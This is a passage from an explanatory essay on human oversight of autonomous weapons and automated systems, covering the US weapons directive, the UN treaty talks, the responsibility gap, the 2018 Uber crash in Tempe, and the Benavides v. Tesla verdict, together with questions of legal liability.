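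The directive also requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or obtain further input. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include some systems that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

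An inspector with the right clearance could check whether the reviews took place and whether the weapon stopped at the edge of its area in tests. "Appropriate" judgement is harder to check because the directive sets no minimum. Unless the commander records in advance which decisions a person will make and why, officials can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate afterwards. The inspector could ask for such a record and then compare it with what happened.

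The directive deals with weapons, so it barely addresses software that recommends targets to people. The military could have followed every rule on autonomous weapons and still carried out the Minab strike. The law of war requires target verification whether or not a machine is involved.

### The talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should limit the types of targets such weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their operation. The draft it worked on in 2025 combined similar limits with a call for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

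The limits on a weapon would be easier to inspect than the commander's judgement. An inspector could read the weapon's settings and find that it may attack only radars, within ten kilometres and for half an hour. To assess judgement, the inspector would also have to find out what the commander knew and considered. "Judgement and control" is still a stronger requirement than the American phrase, because someone can judge a situation before launch and have no control afterwards. The words "appropriate to the context" restore some of the American phrase's flexibility.

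The member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and, according to the legal news service Jurist, gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. The states will decide whether to make it legally binding only after it is drafted. The conference works by consensus, so a few states were able to block a mandate for a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result minimal, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended it as a significant step forward.

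The main positions were as follows:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding agreement. Most governments at the conference argued that states had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
- Russia objected to the procedure and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.
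- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. It wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, a position it had repeated during the conference in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

It is slightly uncertain how many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes them as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

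As Russia argues, existing law applies whatever weapon an attacker uses. That law sets out what an attack must achieve, but it does not specify how much a person must know or do when a machine selects the target. Two states could accept every existing rule and still disagree about whether a one-minute veto is enough. States could settle such questions sooner through voluntary norms than through a treaty, but ignoring those norms would not break the law.

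In the same month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. An inspector would have no text to work from. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the officer who approves every target without understanding it would count as taking part. The White House's published summary of the 2024 meeting did include a narrower understanding, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

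### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed tools and lets vendors and officials shift the blame to the human overseers.

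Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered a risk score at his sentencing although the score's maker kept the method secret. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed such scores with some warnings, partly because the judge still made the final decision. If judges tend to follow the score, that safeguard is weaker than the court assumed.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, by showing that it suits the decision and giving evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An inspector could ask for the experiment behind each claim that a reviewer will catch errors, which is a much stricter check than asking who the reviewer is.

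Imperfect oversight can still be better than none. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when a person was involved, and human reviewers can be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. These points justify keeping some reviewers, but they do not show that a reviewer makes a bad algorithm acceptable.

The AI Act also addresses part of the criticism. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, so a provider may not use an overseer as a substitute for testing or good data. Whether companies respect this will depend on enforcement. Green's claim about false security is also harder to prove than his claim about human performance. It requires evidence that agencies would have rejected a tool if they could not have promised oversight, which a survey of policies cannot provide.

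### When requiring a person lowers accuracy

Davidovic argues that some weapons work better without a person in the loop. A ship's defences may have to respond faster than a person can think, and hundreds of drones that share information may behave in ways that no operator can follow. If a person makes such a system less accurate, requiring one for safety defeats the purpose of the rule. The experiments on human-AI combinations support her argument for tasks where the machine is clearly better than the person.

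She also doubts that control remains meaningful after developers have tuned a system to its operators. Suppose testers keep rejecting correct targets whenever an object that looks like a school bus appears nearby. The developers remove the object from the display, and the testers now agree with the machine. Accuracy has improved, but the operators have lost information that made them hesitate, and in later use the hidden object may be a real school bus.

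If developers reward only agreement when they tune a system, its operators will become compliant. Developers could avoid this by also including wrong recommendations in their tests and rewarding operators for rejecting them. An inspector could ask for the test results on both agreement and rejection, and for a list of everything the developers removed from the screen.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a bad decision of his own to argue for leaving decisions to humans. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that it should not make the decision in close combat, where a child by the road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.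 He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

His own case shows that people can fail at this too, so it does not establish that they are more accurate. His better argument is that ground combat keeps producing situations unlike those in the machine's training. Suppose a machine alone errs in 2% of ordinary cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that adding a person changes these rates to 3% and 30%. The person then reduces total errors if more than about 5% of cases are unfamiliar. A test with only ordinary cases would support removing the person, even if that would increase errors on the battlefield.

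Davidovic and Ramos could therefore agree about a missile defence system at sea and disagree about a patrol in a city. Davidovic would keep the operator wherever tests show that the system works better with one. The most useful document for an inspector would compare the system's performance with and without its operator, including in cases new to both.

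## Who is held responsible when the system fails

A rule that requires human control does not settle who should answer for an accident. The word "responsible" has at least four meanings, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a faulty sensor in the Israeli dairy reports that a full container is empty. The operator presses the button as the alert requires, and milk with detergent in it makes a customer ill.

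- Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a job. The operator has to respond to alerts, and a maintenance manager has to keep the sensors working.
- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the outcome. The operator did so by pressing the button, even if their causal share over many cases is zero.
- Legal liability is what a court can impose. In many countries the dairy would have to compensate the customer even if nobody had been careless.
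- Moral blame depends on how well someone acted, given what they knew and could do. The operator deserves none, because obeying the alert was the best policy. A manager who knew about the sensor and put off a cheap repair may deserve a lot, without having touched the milk.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns its own behaviour, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

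1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The makers of a learning system do not write all its rules. The system derives them from data, so its makers cannot foresee what it will do in every situation.
3. The operator cannot foresee this either, and may be unable to intervene in time.
4. The machine cannot be responsible. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can meaningfully punish it.
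5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths it causes.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. A company that tests self-driving cars in a city can know that its software will misjudge some pedestrians, and that is usually enough for blame, even if the company cannot know which ones. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school is at fault without knowing which child might run out.

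One reply to the argument places responsibility on whoever decided to deploy the system. This works for known weaknesses, but not for a failure that nobody had reason to expect. Another reply divides responsibility among designers, managers and operators, since each had some control and some knowledge. That describes most accidents well, though it can leave each person with too little blame to change their behaviour. Dividing responsibility also fails the tracing condition, which requires one person to have both kinds of understanding.

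An organisation can also assign responsibility in advance, for example by agreeing to pay for any damage its robots cause. This settles who is liable but not who is to blame, because agreeing to pay for an accident does not make anyone at fault. The responsibility gap is therefore a serious problem mainly for moral blame, and mainly when that kind of failure was unforeseeable.

### The moral crumple zone

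*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

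The idea fits a case only if the operator took most of the blame and had little control. It does not fit a drunk driver, who takes most of the blame for a crash but deserves it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US safety board's report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

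| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stand still or stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
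| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The Uber car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in such places. This kind of error was therefore foreseeable, so the responsibility-gap argument does not apply.

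Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay was meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the maximum braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car did not apply it to reduce the impact. In such an emergency, the car effectively relied on the safety driver to brake.

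Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy, the car also stopped in time or slowed considerably.

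About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had mainly recorded unusual events, but could also notice a hazard or a distracted colleague. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber knew before the crash that some safety drivers were breaking its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them, fired nine and retrained nine.

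### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to a video service's records, her account streamed a television show throughout the trip.

She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that in 2023 her lawyers said she had been reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. According to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023), Uber banned phone use during supervision but told drivers to keep their phones at hand for messages. If so, its instructions conflicted. The camera did not capture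 what she was looking at, so the video does not show which screen it was.

The safety board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a critic's analysis of the crash, argues that this conclusion contradicts the board's account of how badly people monitor automation. The board did call the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Its conclusion is consistent with that account if "cause" does not imply blame, and the board says it does not assign blame. But readers can easily take "probable cause" as a verdict on the driver.

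### The prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, which avoided a court precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She also advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the video probably did not show this accurately.

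The case against Vasquez then returned to the local office, which charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

Under Arizona law, negligent homicide means causing a death by failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Endangerment means knowingly ignoring such a risk, whether or not anyone dies. The plea therefore established that Vasquez had been reckless, but not that she was guilty of causing the death.

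### How much control she had

The safety board calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. A calculation from the distances gives slightly longer, about 2.6 seconds. The car was 74 metres away, travelling at 72 km/h, and needed about 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres to react. The brakes and steering worked, and nothing blocked the view.

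That is enough time for a driver who is already alert, but not for everyone who supervises a machine. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, drivers who had been monitoring the car took a median of 4.5 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. An attentive safety driver would probably have braked in time or at least reduced the impact speed, but some attentive drivers would have done neither.

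So Elish's idea fits only partly. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and deserved some of the blame for not taking it. Uber had removed two other safeguards and knew that its drivers used phones, but it was not prosecuted, and the criminal courts blamed only Vasquez.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 100 km/h while he bent down to look for it. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who had stopped to look at the stars with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo was severely injured.

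McGee admitted being distracted and settled separately, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Tesla refused to settle for $60 million. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

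The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads of that kind, monitored the driver with a camera, made the car brake for hazards outside the lane and given better warnings. They also relied on Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, later revealed to be staged, containing the claim that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Before the trial, the judge dismissed the claims of faulty manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. But she held that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

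In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This is a strong objection to the claim about braking, since a car that brakes while the driver is pressing the accelerator creates other dangers. It is weaker against the other two design claims, because a camera might have made McGee look up before he reached the intersection, and without Autopilot he might not have taken his eyes off the road at all. Neither is certain, because drivers also reach for phones in ordinary cars.

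In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse it or to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its brief in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

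### Why the two outcomes differ

Judged on control alone, Uber was more responsible for the Tempe crash than Tesla was for the one in Key Largo. Uber's software set the speed in Tempe, and the company had disabled the emergency braking, whereas the driver in Key Largo was pressing the accelerator. Differences in control therefore do not explain why Vasquez was convicted while Tesla had to share the blame.

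The kind of legal proceeding explains more of the difference in who is held responsible. A civil jury can divide fault and requires less proof, whereas a criminal court decides only whether the accused is guilty. Uber settled before a civil jury could divide fault, while Tesla went to trial. Tesla drivers have also faced criminal charges. NHPR mentions one whom California prosecutors charged with manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people.

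Uber had trained Vasquez and was paying her to watch for its system's mistakes, whereas McGee was Tesla's customer. The jury in his case could therefore consider whether Tesla had encouraged him to trust the car too much. Elish's idea does not fit his case, since he had a great deal of control and Tesla did not escape blame.

### Criminal and military law

Whether an operator who relied on a faulty system committed a crime depends largely on what they knew. National laws vary, but the table shows the usual legal position for an operator who approves an attack on civilians because a machine labelled them a military target.

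| The operator | Ordinary criminal law | War crime of attacking civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the error and let the attack proceed | Murder or a similar crime | Yes |
| Suspected an error and did not check | Reckless killing | Disputed |
| Should have noticed but did not | Negligent killing, if the carelessness was gross | Generally no |
| Could not have noticed | No crime | No |

The second row is disputed because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for this crime, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

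Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, points out that automation bias can move an operator down this table. An operator who trusts the machine too much may honestly believe that the target is lawful, and so lack the state of mind that the crime requires. Coco uses the Patriot crew of 2003 as an example. If they had shot down a civilian aircraft instead of a British jet, a war-crime conviction would have been very unlikely, because they had checked the label and received no contrary answer.

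Training operators about automation bias, or warning them about it in a manual, could make it easier to blame them, even if it does nothing to improve their decisions. An officer who knows about the bias and still does not check the system's output comes closer to recklessness than one who has never heard of it.

A commander can be held criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to act. But this doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have. A commander who approved a system despite known faults may instead face a charge under national military law, such as dereliction of duty, which lawyers have discussed in relation to the Minab strike. The state can also owe reparations under international law even if no individual is guilty, so victims may still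 have a remedy if a prosecution fails.

### Remedies for misplaced blame

Making manufacturers liable puts pressure on the companies that can change the design. After the Tempe crash, Uber left the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes were feasible, and stronger liability might have led Uber to make them earlier.

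The business groups supporting Tesla reply that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax" and will keep safety features off the market. That could happen if juries punish a company for adding one safety feature without adding all the others. But too little liability can also discourage safety improvements. Suppose a $50 million improvement would prevent $100 million of harm. A maker that expects to pay for a third of the harm would save only $33 million, so it has no financial reason to make the improvement unless doing so would clear it of fault altogether. Punitive damages can correct this, though their size is hard to predict.

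Decision logs help to establish who could have done what. Uber's data show when the software detected Herzberg and when the alert sounded, to a fraction of a second. Without these data, Vasquez's lawyers could not have shown how late the warning came, and prosecutors could not have disproved her account of the tablet. Logging only the operator's actions would make misplaced blame more likely, so organisations should also record their own decisions, such as why they removed a second person.

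Courts also need the logs to be kept for longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act. A pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida shows that Benavides Leon's estate sued two years after the crash. An organisation should therefore preserve the relevant logs as soon as an accident happens, regardless of when they would normally be deleted.

Legal duties on the deploying organisation cover staffing and supervision, which neither the operator nor an outside manufacturer controls. These duties can prevent injuries, but only if a regulator checks compliance. The safety board recommended that Arizona approve test programmes only if they have a plan for inattentive operators. It also wanted the federal government to make safety self-assessments compulsory, because only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test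 in California alone. Uber went back to two people per car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

Operators also need protection when they refuse to follow a machine. Coco gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not respond with force. He was right, but protection that covers only correct refusals would not help an operator who has to decide under uncertainty. An officer who thinks there is a 40% chance that a target is a school should refuse to strike it, even though 60% of such refusals will turn out to be unnecessary. Employers and courts should therefore judge a refusal by the evidence the operator had at the time.

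This protection should also cover refusing the working arrangement. By the time Vasquez looked up, it was too late to refuse anything, so a safety driver in her position would have benefited more from the right to refuse, months earlier, to supervise the car alone.
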